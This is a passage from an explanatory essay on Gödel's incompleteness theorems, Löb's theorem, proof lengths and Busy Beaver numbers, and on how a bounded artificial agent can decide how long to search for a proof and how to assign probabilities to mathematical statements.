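# Reasoning under incompleteness and uncertainty for bounded artificial agents

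## What do the incompleteness theorems say about a reasoner?

The incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The first states, roughly, that any consistent system of axioms with enough arithmetic in it can neither prove nor disprove some statements of arithmetic. The second states that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Both bear on artificial agents because a program that draws conclusions only from stated assumptions by fixed rules is working within a formal system, and a faster processor does not remove that system's limits. A bounded agent, meaning one with limited time and memory for reasoning, will also miss most of the proofs that do exist. Researchers use logic, probability and decision theory to study how such an agent can still hold sensible beliefs and make sensible choices about things it has not proved and perhaps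 cannot prove, including its own future behaviour.

Zach recounts in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’* that the mathematician David Hilbert proposed in 1921 to put all of mathematics into an axiomatic system and then prove, by elementary means, that no contradiction follows from the axioms. Hilbert also assumed that the usual axioms for the whole numbers would settle every question about them, and asked for a proof. Gödel set out to contribute to this programme, but his attempt needed a definition of arithmetical truth inside arithmetic, and he found that no such definition exists.

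### Formal systems and Peano Arithmetic

A formal system consists of a language, axioms that a program can list, and rules of proof that a program can check. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language, and sound if it proves only true statements. A sound system is always consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. Scott Aaronson's blog post *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines* gives the example of someone who believes in a giant purple bogeyman on the moon. The belief is false, but it may be consistent with everything else the person believes about bogeymen.

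The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) lists the axioms. Zero is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and every number except zero is a successor. Two axioms govern addition (x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y)) and two govern multiplication (x × 0 = 0, and x × Sy = x + (x × y)). These seven axioms form Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which is too weak to prove that x + y = y + x. PA adds induction, which says that if zero has a property, and the successor of any number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it. PA has one induction axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many, but a program can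 easily recognise them.

Checking a proof is also mechanical. Oberhoff's checker is a few lines long. It accepts a proof if and only if every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and the last line is the statement in question. In 1931, before there were computers, Gödel needed a chain of 46 definitions to show that proof checking is mechanical. A program can therefore list every theorem of PA by going through all finite strings of symbols and printing the last line of each valid proof. The list never ends, so the program can confirm that a statement is a theorem but cannot confirm in the same way that a statement is not one.

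### The first theorem

A theory cannot be complete if it is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. Little arithmetic is needed, since Robinson arithmetic (Q) is enough.

The quickest proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a formal system were sound, complete and able to express statements about programs, a program could determine whether any program M halts by searching through all the system's proofs until it found one of either "M halts" or "M never halts". Completeness would guarantee that the search ends, and soundness would guarantee that the answer is right. This would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

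This argument assumes that a system about numbers can express statements about programs, which needs justification. The course handout *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* shows that for every machine and input there is a formula, written with addition, multiplication and logical symbols, that some number satisfies exactly when the machine accepts the input. The number encodes an accepting run. Oberhoff adds that even Q can prove the result of any finite computation. For example, if a program outputs 7 on input 3, Q proves that it does. He compares the formula for a computable function to the function's source code, written in a programming language contained in arithmetic.

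The argument also assumed soundness, while the theorem requires only consistency. Aaronson closes this gap with a variant of the halting problem. Given a machine M, a program P must accept if M accepts, reject if M rejects, and give either answer if M runs forever, but it must always stop. No program can do this. If one could, it would be easy to build from it a program Q* that always stops and that, given the description of any machine, answers the opposite of what that machine answers when run on its own description. When run on its own description, Q* would have to reject if it accepts and accept if it rejects, so it could only run forever, which contradicts the requirement that it stop. But a complete and consistent system would yield such a P, which would search for a proof or a refutation of "M accepts" and answer accordingly. If M accepts, the system can reproduce the run and prove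 that it does, so a refutation would make the system inconsistent. Likewise, if M rejects, a proof of "M accepts" would make the system inconsistent. If M runs forever, the system may well prove something false, but this doesn't affect the argument because P may then give either answer.

Gödel's own proof goes further by producing a particular statement that the system cannot decide. He first coded statements and proofs as numbers. Oberhoff's version of the coding reads a string of symbols as a number written in base k, where k is the size of the alphabet. With this coding, the provability predicate □φ is a formula of arithmetic that is true exactly when some number codes a proof of φ.

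The next ingredient is the diagonal lemma. For any property A that the language can express, there is a sentence D such that the system proves "D if and only if the code of D has property A". The construction resembles a program that prints its own source code. We start with the formula "the result of filling the blank in formula x with the code of x has property A" and fill its blank with its own code. The resulting sentence is D, which attributes property A to its own code.

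Applying the lemma to unprovability gives the Gödel sentence G, for which the system proves G ↔ ¬□G. If the system proved G, it could also verify that proof and so prove □G, which is equivalent to ¬G, making the system inconsistent. If a consistent system proved ¬G, it would prove that a proof of G exists, even though none does and the system could show of each particular number that it does not code one. Such a system would be unsound but still consistent, so Gödel excluded this case with an extra assumption. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for that assumption by using a different sentence, in effect "for every proof of this sentence there is a shorter disproof".

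As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, the lemma shows only that G is provably equivalent to the sentence stating that G is unprovable, not that the two have the same meaning. The proof uses only this equivalence, so the usual gloss that G "says of itself" that it is unprovable should not carry much weight. If the system is consistent, G has no proof, and G is therefore true.

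### Consistency and truth

If ⊥ stands for an absurdity such as 0 = 1, then a system's consistency is the arithmetical statement ¬□⊥, meaning that the system has no proof of ⊥. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system with listable axioms and enough arithmetic (somewhat more than the first theorem needs) does not prove this statement about itself. The proof uses the fact that the argument that a consistent system cannot prove G is elementary enough for PA to carry out. PA therefore proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

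An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so a system's proof of its own consistency would have been worth little anyway. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* argues that the damage is to Hilbert's hope of justifying strong systems from a weak and uncontroversial one. If ZFC, the standard set theory axioms that suffice for practically all ordinary mathematics, cannot prove its own consistency, then no weaker system can prove it either. Proofs from outside the system are still possible, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent with a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers and that PA cannot justify.

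The theorem also depends on how one expresses provability. Rosser's definition counts a proof only if no smaller number codes a proof of the opposite statement. If the system is consistent, the same statements are provable under this definition as under the usual one. But the system can now easily prove its own "consistency", because it has a proof that 0 ≠ 1 and need only check that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof that 0 = 1. A designer could therefore build a program that certifies itself in this sense, but the certificate would be no evidence that the program is consistent in the ordinary sense.

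Alfred Tarski's theorem states that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. That is, no formula True(x) satisfies True(φ) ↔ φ for every statement φ of the language. If one did, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", the liar paradox, and the system would contradict itself. Gödel reached this result in 1930, before the incompleteness theorems, and a weak form of the first theorem follows directly from it. Arithmetic can define provability but not truth, so the two differ. If everything provable is true, some truths must therefore be unprovable.

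### Löb's theorem

A reasoner might try to prove something more modest than its own consistency, namely that if it proves a particular statement φ, then φ is true. In symbols, this is □φ → φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system can prove this only if it can already prove φ, which makes the guarantee useless.

The derivation needs three facts about □, which hold for PA and every stronger system of the usual kind.

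- (P1) If the system proves φ, it proves □φ. A proof of φ is a finite object, and the system can verify it.
- (P2) The system proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Put a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ one after the other, add the line χ, and the result is a proof of χ.
- (P3) The system proves □φ → □□φ. This is P1 again, now carried out inside the system, and for PA the details fill about a dozen tedious pages.

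Assume the system proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". The system proves each line below.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), one half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by P2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by P2.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by P3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the assumption.
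9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by P1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares this with a joke proof that Santa Claus exists, which starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". That reasoning is a paradox, but replacing "true" with "provable" turns it into a theorem, because the step that causes the trouble, from the provability of φ to φ, then has to be assumed, at line 8.

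The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses the system's consistency. If the system proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. Tarski's theorem follows too. A truth predicate would satisfy P1 to P3 and give the assumption of line 8 for every φ, so the system would prove every φ.

The system can prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself: □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The proof applies Löb's theorem to that sentence. Together with P1, P2 and propositional logic, the sentence forms a calculus called provability logic. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that this calculus captures all the general laws of □ that PA can prove. One can often use it to work out what a proof-based agent will conclude about its own proofs, or about those of a similar agent, without coding proofs as numbers.

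Löb's theorem also has a benign consequence. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. It is, because it satisfies line 8 by construction.

Writers on AI safety usually treat these theorems as impossibility results. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists Gödel's, Tarski's and Löb's theorems among the limits of deduction, and concludes that such results rule out complete guarantees of security. It describes Löb's theorem as showing that a consistent system cannot in general prove its own soundness. That is correct, but the theorem is more precise, since it shows that a system proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ. The conclusion about guarantees needs qualifying, because the theorems prevent a system from guaranteeing its own soundness but still allow a stronger system to guarantee it. For example, ZFC proves that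 everything PA proves is true, though anyone who relies on that proof must trust ZFC.

### Four ways out, and what each costs

Since the first theorem forbids a combination of four properties, giving up any one of them is a way out.

The first incompleteness theorem assumes that a program can list the theory's axioms. True arithmetic, the theory that takes every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, does not meet this condition, and it is consistent, complete and sound. But because no program can list its axioms, no program can check its proofs, and by Tarski's theorem the language of arithmetic cannot even define the set of true statements. An agent that has to run on a computer therefore cannot use true arithmetic to avoid incompleteness.

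Another way to avoid incompleteness is to give up some arithmetic. Presburger arithmetic, which Mojżesz Presburger studied in 1929, keeps addition of whole numbers and drops multiplication. It is complete and also decidable, meaning that a program can determine for every statement whether it is a theorem. (Any complete system with listable axioms is decidable, because a program can list the theorems until either the statement or its negation appears.) Its language can express that every number is even or odd, but not that there are infinitely many primes. It also cannot describe the run of an arbitrary program, so an agent confined to it could not reason about software, including its own. The operations matter less than the kind of numbers they apply to. Tarski showed that the theory of the real numbers is complete and decidable with both addition and multiplication, and so is elementary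 Euclidean geometry. The equation x² + y² = 3 has infinitely many solutions in real numbers and none in whole numbers, and no program can answer questions about whole-number solutions in general. The theorem also does not apply to an agent whose world is strictly finite, since the agent could in principle check every case.

The logician Dan Willard has worked on this border for decades, focusing on the second theorem. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, calls a system self-justifying if it proves its own consistency for a given method of deduction and is in fact consistent. The proof is short because one of the system's axioms states that the system is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, by the second theorem, but Willard found systems weak enough to remain consistent when the axiom is added.

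These systems recognise addition as a total function, but not multiplication, as the titles of papers cited in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) show. They can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two numbers have a product. This affects a basic part of Gödel's method, because joining two strings coded as numbers involves multiplying, and P2 rests on joining two proofs. Even so, the systems with total addition can prove their consistency only for a restricted style of proof, the semantic tableau, which does without the step from "φ" and "φ → χ" to "χ". To cover proofs that use that step, Willard has to weaken the arithmetic until the system no longer proves that every number has a successor. Results by Pavel Pudlák, Solovay and others show that natural systems that do prove this cannot prove their own consistency for such proofs.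 So a reasoner that knows much less arithmetic than a schoolchild can verify its own consistency, but that consistency is something it was told to assume.

In classical logic, a single contradiction proves everything. Given both p and "not p", we can infer "p or q" from p, for any q at all, and then infer q from "p or q" and "not p". An inconsistent system is therefore complete in a trivial sense, but its proofs carry no information, since it proves both that a bridge will hold and that it will fall. Paraconsistent logics tolerate inconsistency by blocking one of these steps, which keeps a contradiction local, but everyday reasoning constantly uses the steps they block.

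The remaining option is to accept incompleteness, as mathematicians do in practice. The reasoner keeps checkable proofs, full arithmetic and, it hopes, consistency, but some questions stay open. It may add axioms later. For example, someone who trusts ZFC can add the statement that ZFC is consistent and get a stronger system, ZFC⁺. The second theorem applies to ZFC⁺ as well, so the next step is to add the consistency of ZFC⁺. This process can continue through infinitely many stages and beyond, until no program can list the stages.

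Each of these steps requires the reasoner to trust the axioms beyond what they prove. Gödel pointed out in a 1951 lecture that a person who perceives with certainty that some axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, which does not follow from the axioms. (J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose later built on such remarks to argue that minds are not machines, but most logicians reject their argument.) An artificial agent can't use consistency alone to decide which axioms to add. If PA is consistent, then so is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Aaronson calls such theories "self-hating". An agent that adopted this axiom would never derive a contradiction, but it would wrongly believe that one can be derived from PA.

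### What the theorems leave alone

Mathematicians have proved many interesting and important results despite incompleteness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ZFC is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, and the sentences that Gödel's method yields are enormously complicated when written out in full and of no independent interest. But some natural statements are also unprovable in a particular system. Goodstein's theorem, for example, says that certain sequences of whole numbers always come back down to zero, even though they can grow to immense size. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it cannot be proved in PA.

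Unprovability is always relative to a system, as Goodstein's theorem also illustrates. Any statement that one system fails to prove is provable in another, if only in one that takes it as an axiom. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, is careful to write of truths that do not follow from "those axioms", meaning the ones a given system starts with. A caption in Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel’s Proof Works* (2020) is less precise: "Every mathematical system will have some statements that can never be proved." Presburger arithmetic is a counterexample, since every statement in its language can be proved or refuted, and "never" should read "never from these axioms".

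The word "undecidable" is also easy to misunderstand because it has two meanings. A statement is undecidable in a given system if the system neither proves nor refutes it. A problem, such as the halting problem, is undecidable if no one program answers all of its infinitely many cases, though any single case may be easy. An undecidable statement is also not necessarily "true but unprovable". ZFC neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no indication of whether it is true, false or without a truth value.

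Unprovable truths are common. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that for every consistent system of the relevant kind there is a number L such that the system never proves, of any particular string, that the shortest program that prints it is longer than L symbols. Yet this is true of all but finitely many strings. Suppose a program searched for such a proof and printed the first string it found one for. If L is large enough, the program is itself shorter than L symbols, so it would have printed the string with less code than was proved necessary. The system could verify this, and would then contradict itself. *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts L for Python programs at well under 10,000. So when a bounded agent looks for the best compression of a sizable dataset, it will almost never be able to prove that it has found it.

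## What should an agent do when time runs out before a proof?

An agent can be ignorant in three ways. It may not have observed a fact, such as whether a sealed box contains a coin. It may have all the information it needs but not have done the calculation, as when it wants the prime factors of a 600-digit number. Or its axioms may leave the question open however long it calculates, as Peano arithmetic leaves open Goodstein's theorem. The agent can resolve the first kind by looking and the second with enough computing time, but the third requires new axioms. While a search for a proof is still running, the agent often cannot tell whether it needs more time or new axioms, and it may have to act before it finds out.

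### Logical omniscience

In the standard theories of knowledge and belief, an agent can be uncertain only because it lacks observations. In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) trace this to a model that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962. The model represents an agent's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds, one for each way the agent thinks reality might be. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them. If it believes some axioms, then those axioms and everything that follows from them are true in every world in the set, so the agent believes every theorem. Logicians call this idealisation logical omniscience.

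Bayesian theory makes the same assumption. It assigns probabilities to possible worlds, and a statement that holds in all of them gets credence 1, whether or not anyone has proved it. In decision theory, the agent then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, with no allowance for the time and computation needed to find it. Schut and Wooldridge (2002) point out in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* that choosing this way seems to require unlimited time and computing power.

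Some philosophers defend the study of ideal agents by comparing it to physics without friction. They first work out how an ideal agent would think, then judge real agents by how close they come. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* objects that physicists later add friction back, while many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. It also uses an example from Christopher Cherniak to show how far away the ideal is. To check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table, an agent must go through 2¹⁴⁰ rows. (The encyclopedia calls these rows pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) Cherniak's imagined supercomputer would need 20 billion years, even at about two trillion trillion rows a second.

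Robert Stalnaker raised a worse problem for the present question in 1991, in a passage that Klassen and colleagues quote. He argued that computation makes no sense as an activity of an agent that already knows every consequence of what it knows. Such an agent never gains anything from further thinking, so a theory that assumes logical omniscience cannot determine when a real agent should stop.

Agents also go wrong when they assume that another agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. In *Belief and Incompleteness*, Konolige imagines two advanced programs about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and it does. The first then argues that the second must also know whether White can force a win, and on reflection the second agrees. They conclude that there is no reason to play. Chess is a finite game, so the rules do determine whether White can force a win,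 but no foreseeable computer could search the whole tree of possible games to find out.

One repair is to separate what follows from an agent's beliefs from what the agent can work out. Klassen and colleagues grade what it can work out by the effort required. A statement is in level k if the agent can confirm it by splitting into cases, with the splits nested at most k deep. Suppose an agent has learned "p or q" and "if p or q, then r". At level 0 it does not believe r. At level 1 it can consider the cases where p is true and where p is false. If p is true, r follows immediately. If p is false, q must be true, so r follows again, and r is therefore in level 1. The logic describes what the agent would believe after a given amount of effort, but some other mechanism must determine how much effort to spend.

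### Can an agent in a finite world escape?

Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent can eliminate the questions its axioms never settle. PA is a theory of infinitely many numbers, but our universe has a finite capacity for information. Using a physical limit that Lloyd calculated, Hibbard estimates that the universe has at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ possible states over the next trillion years. The agent would therefore only ever need to reason about a finite number of environments, histories and policies.

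A program can decide every statement about a finite domain by quantifier elimination. It replaces "every x has property A" with "the first object has A, and the second has A", and so on through the domain. It replaces "some x has A" with the same list joined by "or". Hibbard's example is an arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, where 2 × 2 = 1. There, "some number multiplied by itself gives 2" becomes "0 × 0 = 2 or 1 × 1 = 2 or 2 × 2 = 2". The three products are 0, 1 and 1, so the statement is false. Every statement comes out true or false this way, so the theory is complete, consistent and decidable. Gödel's second theorem does not apply, because the theory cannot express the claim that no proof leads to a contradiction. A finite domain can code only finitely many proofs.

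Hibbard is right that the theorems do not apply to such a theory, but deciding a statement in it can still take more resources than an agent has. Quantifier elimination could turn a statement about every possible state of the universe into a list of up to 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ clauses. The universe can hold only about 10¹²⁴ bits, so a list that long could not be written down. Hibbard suggests that equations and procedures could stand in for such lists. He also concedes that an agent may lack the resources for quantifier elimination, may have to search for ordinary proofs instead, and may fail to find some of them. He correctly calls this a different problem from Gödel's, but the agent is still left waiting for a proof. Similarly, "White has a forced win" is decidable because it is a statement about a finite domain, but that did not help the chess programs.

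### How long can a proof be?

Another reason for an agent in a finite world to keep its infinite mathematics is that strong theories can make proofs much shorter. The clearest examples are statements about consistency with a limit on proof length. For a theory T, let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of n symbols in T leads to a contradiction. This is a finite claim because a program could check every string of n symbols, although the number of strings grows exponentially with n. The statement itself is short because writing n takes only about log n digits.

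Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the shortest proof of Con(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0, so the proof is exponentially longer than the statement. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reports that a more convenient rule for naming objects raises the bound to about n/(log n)². If n is a trillion, the proof needs hundreds of millions of symbols, up to a constant factor, although n itself takes only 40 binary digits to write in the statement. Pudlák also found that proofs of length polynomial in n exist for theories such as PA and ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. A stronger theory that proves T is consistent can prove each Con(n) in about log n symbols by substituting the number n into that result.

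The lower bound comes from adding a length limit to Gödel's construction, as Buss (2021) sketches in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no proof in T shorter than a certain length". If T is consistent, the sentence is true, so any proof of it must be long. But T can derive the sentence from Con(n), so Con(n) cannot have a short proof either. Buss adds that replacing n with a short description of an enormous number gives short true sentences whose proofs are too long for anyone to write.

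Gödel had announced a more dramatic result, his speed-up theorem, in 1936. PA covers only numbers, second-order arithmetic also covers sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic also covers sets of those sets, and so on. Some theorems have such short proofs in one of these systems, compared with the system below it, that no program can take the length of the higher system's proof and calculate a limit on the length of the shortest proof in the lower one for every theorem that both systems prove. Gödel measured length in steps and never published his argument. Others proved the result for length in symbols, and *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps.

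These theorems concern statements that logicians built for the purpose. Pudlák (1998) says in *The Lengths of Proofs* that nobody can yet show that a natural statement, such as the four colour theorem, has only long proofs in a strong theory like ZF. Even for the artificial statements, much is conjecture. As *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) recounts, Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for the stronger theory formed by adding to T the axiom that T is consistent. Conjectures of this kind are very hard to prove because they imply that P is not equal to NP, which means that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly.

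No computable function gives an upper bound on the size of a provable formula's shortest proof in first-order logic. If one did, a program could decide whether any formula is provable by checking every proof up to that bound, but this problem is undecidable. So an agent has no general way to compute how long it must search before failing to find a proof shows that none exists.

### Busy Beaver numbers

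Some Busy Beaver numbers are known, some remain unknown, and some cannot be determined from the usual axioms. These numbers concern Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape and have a fixed number of internal states. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape. Tibor Radó introduced the function in 1962, and it grows faster than any computable function, as *The New Lower Bound on Busy Beaver of 6* (2025) notes. If we knew BB(n), we could solve the halting problem for all such n-state machines, since any machine still running after BB(n) steps would never stop.

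Marxen and Buntrock found the machine that gives BB(5) its value, 47,176,870, in September 1989. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) later proved that value by deciding whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, with the proof assistant Coq checking the argument. Anyone who had to act on the value of BB(5) in the 35 years after 1989 could have used the right number without a proof.

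Nobody knows the value of BB(6). A lower bound from 2022 already had more digits than the universe has atoms, and a contributor broke the record twice in June 2025 (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The bound now stands above 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1, where 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 machines were still undecided on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. One of them, Antihydra, halts only if repeatedly applying a simple arithmetic rule eventually produces a particular outcome. This resembles the Collatz problem, and such problems are notoriously hard. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra runs forever, but nobody has proved it.

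For large enough n, ZF cannot settle the value of BB(n). The standard demonstration is a machine that lists all proofs in ZF and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this without proving its own consistency. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a 7,910-state machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle. The record was down to 432 states by August 2025, and it fell in four steps to 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026, partly with the help of ChatGPT and Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. So the first value that ZF cannot prove lies somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215), and adding the axiom of choice makes no difference. Aaronson conjectured that independence begins by n = 20 for ZF and by n = 10 for PA. In a comment on his *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he wrote that after the 2025 record he ought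 to lower his guess.

An agent can be confident of a statement that its axioms cannot prove. Anyone who trusts ZF should be confident that the 215-state machine runs forever, even though ZF cannot prove it. A long failure to find a proof is only weak evidence that none exists. Almost 35 years passed between Marxen and Buntrock's discovery of their five-state machine and the proof that no other halting machine of that size runs longer. Someone watching could easily have suspected that the axioms do not settle the question, but the proof, as BusyBeaverWiki notes, uses only techniques that ZF can formalise.

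### When is more thinking worth it?

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss discusses, Gödel asked how many steps the best possible machine needs to find out whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. If the number grew only in proportion to n or n², we could pick an n so large that when the machine finds no proof, "it makes no sense to think more about the problem". Gödel thought such slow growth was entirely possible. It would mean that P equals NP, which Buss doubts. He argues that mathematics is hard for people and machines alike, and that part of the difficulty is finding out whether a statement has a proof of reasonable length.

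A bounded agent has to weigh the expected benefit of more thinking against the time and effort it takes. Herbert Simon began the study of decision-makers with limited abilities in the 1950s and argued that they "satisfice", settling for an option that is good enough. In the 1960s I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility, from "type II" rationality, which also takes into account the time and effort spent deliberating.

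Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a procedure in 1991, as Schut and Wooldridge describe. At any moment the agent has a default act, the one that currently looks best, and a set of computations it could carry out first. The net value of a computation is

expected utility of the act chosen afterwards − expected utility of the default act − cost of the time spent.

While any computation has a positive expected net value, the agent carries out the one with the highest. When none does, it performs the default act. A computation has no value if it could not change what the agent does.

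Suppose an agent must choose between a safe act that yields 6 and a risky act that yields 10 if a mathematical statement S is true and nothing otherwise. The agent has a credence of 0.5 in S. (How it could reasonably arrive at that credence is a separate problem.) The risky act has an expected value of 5, so the agent should choose the safe act by default. If it could settle S first, it would get 10 half the time, when S turned out to be true, and 6 the other half. The average is 8, which is 2 more than the safe act yields, so settling S is worth 2.

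Now suppose the search settles S only 40% of the time, whether S is true or false. Otherwise the agent learns nothing and takes the safe act. The expected payoff is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.8, so the search is worth 0.8, and the agent should search only if the resources it uses are worth less than that. With these payoffs, a search that settles S with probability q is worth 2q.

It matters that the chance does not depend on whether S is true. Consider a search that can only refute S, and does so 40% of the time when S is false. This search is useful even though a refutation leaves the agent with the safe act it would have chosen anyway, because finding nothing makes S more likely. The search finds nothing with probability 0.8, and the agent's credence in S then rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The risky act is now worth 6.25, so the agent takes it. On average the agent gets 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 6.2,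 so the search is worth 0.2.

Unprovability affects the decision only through q. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to its axioms settling S, independently of whether S is true. If they do settle it, a month of searching has an 80% chance of success. The overall chance is again 40%, and the first month is worth 0.8. If that search fails, the probability that the axioms leave S open rises from 1/2 to 5/6. Assuming a second month would also have an 80% chance of success if a proof or refutation exists, the overall chance is now about 13%, and the month is worth only 0.27. If each month of searching lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, the agent should search for one month and then take the safe act.

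The agent can do this without ever learning whether S was unprovable. If S has no proof or refutation, or if its shortest proof would take a thousand years to find, another month of searching has no chance of success, so the agent should treat the two cases alike. Sometimes the agent can know in advance that a search will fail. For example, an agent that reasons in ZF, and trusts it, should spend no time trying to prove in ZF that the 215-state machine runs forever.

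### Answers that improve with time

A search for a proof suits an agent with a deadline poorly because it gives no answer until it finishes, even if only one step remains. Computer scientists prefer to give such agents anytime algorithms, which return an answer whenever they are stopped and return better answers the longer they run. For example, a route planner can start with any tour of the delivery addresses and keep improving it. A designer can run the algorithm many times to measure its performance profile, which is the expected quality of its answer after each amount of time.

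An agent can use these profiles to divide its time among several problems. Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean studied a robot courier that has to improve its tour and also plan the paths between stops. Suppose the tour is due by one deadline, but path planning can continue until a later one. Their scheduler works backwards, first giving all the time between the deadlines to path planning, since a better tour would come too late. It then divides the earlier time into slices and gives each to the task that will gain most from it. Boddy and Dean proved that this schedule is the best possible if each task has diminishing returns and the value of one answer does not depend on the other.

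If the agent could improve its credence in S while it searched for a proof, it could use that credence as the courier uses the tour, acting on it whenever time ran out.

### Reasoning about reasoning

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation that takes time. To be fully rational about this, an agent would first have to estimate whether the estimate was worth making, and so on without end. Calculating the exact value is also infeasible in practice, because the agent would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow.

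Russell and Wefald simplify this in two ways. Their agent looks only one step ahead and picks the computation that appears to bring the largest immediate benefit. It also values each computation as if it would have to act right afterwards. This takes little computation, but it can make the agent stop too soon, because many proofs depend on lemmas that are useless without further steps. Suppose that in the example above the search consists of two steps, each with a penalty of 0.3, and that the first step proves a lemma that is useless without the second. Together the steps bring a benefit of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.6, so the agent should take them. But the first step alone brings no benefit and a penalty of 0.3, so an agent that looks one step ahead never starts.

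Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different answer in 1993, called bounded optimality. They defined rationality in terms of the best program, whereas earlier definitions used the best act or the best computation. Let V(p) be the utility obtained when machine M runs program p in environment E. A bounded optimal agent runs a program with the highest V(p) among all the programs M can run. Time spent thinking lowers V(p) automatically, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out scores badly, although it satisfies an older standard that Russell calls calculative rationality, which requires an agent to find the act that was best when it started thinking.

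This definition stops the regress because the agent no longer has to justify its thinking. If the best program for the example is "search for an hour, then take the safe act", the agent can run it without calculating whether the hour is worthwhile. A program that does estimate the value of its computations is better only if the estimates save more time than they take. The definition also never requires the impossible, since it compares only programs that the machine can run.

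The designer now has the hard job of finding the program. A best program exists for a finite machine, but one megabyte of program memory can hold about 2 to the power 8 million programs, far too many to try. Which program is best also depends on the environment. For example, searching for an hour may be the best rule where most questions have short proofs, but a waste of time where most don't.

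## What must be given up to put probabilities on mathematics?

In the calculations about when to stop searching for a proof, the agent started with a credence of 0.5 in the mathematical statement S, but we gave no reason why 0.5 is reasonable and 0.99 is not. When an agent lacks observations, probability theory first requires its credences to be coherent, meaning that they respect the logical relations between statements. No program can meet that requirement for arithmetic, so anyone who wants to put probabilities on mathematics has to give something up.

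### Coherent credences

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) define coherence relative to a theory such as PA. An assignment P, which gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1, is coherent if it meets two conditions.

- If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
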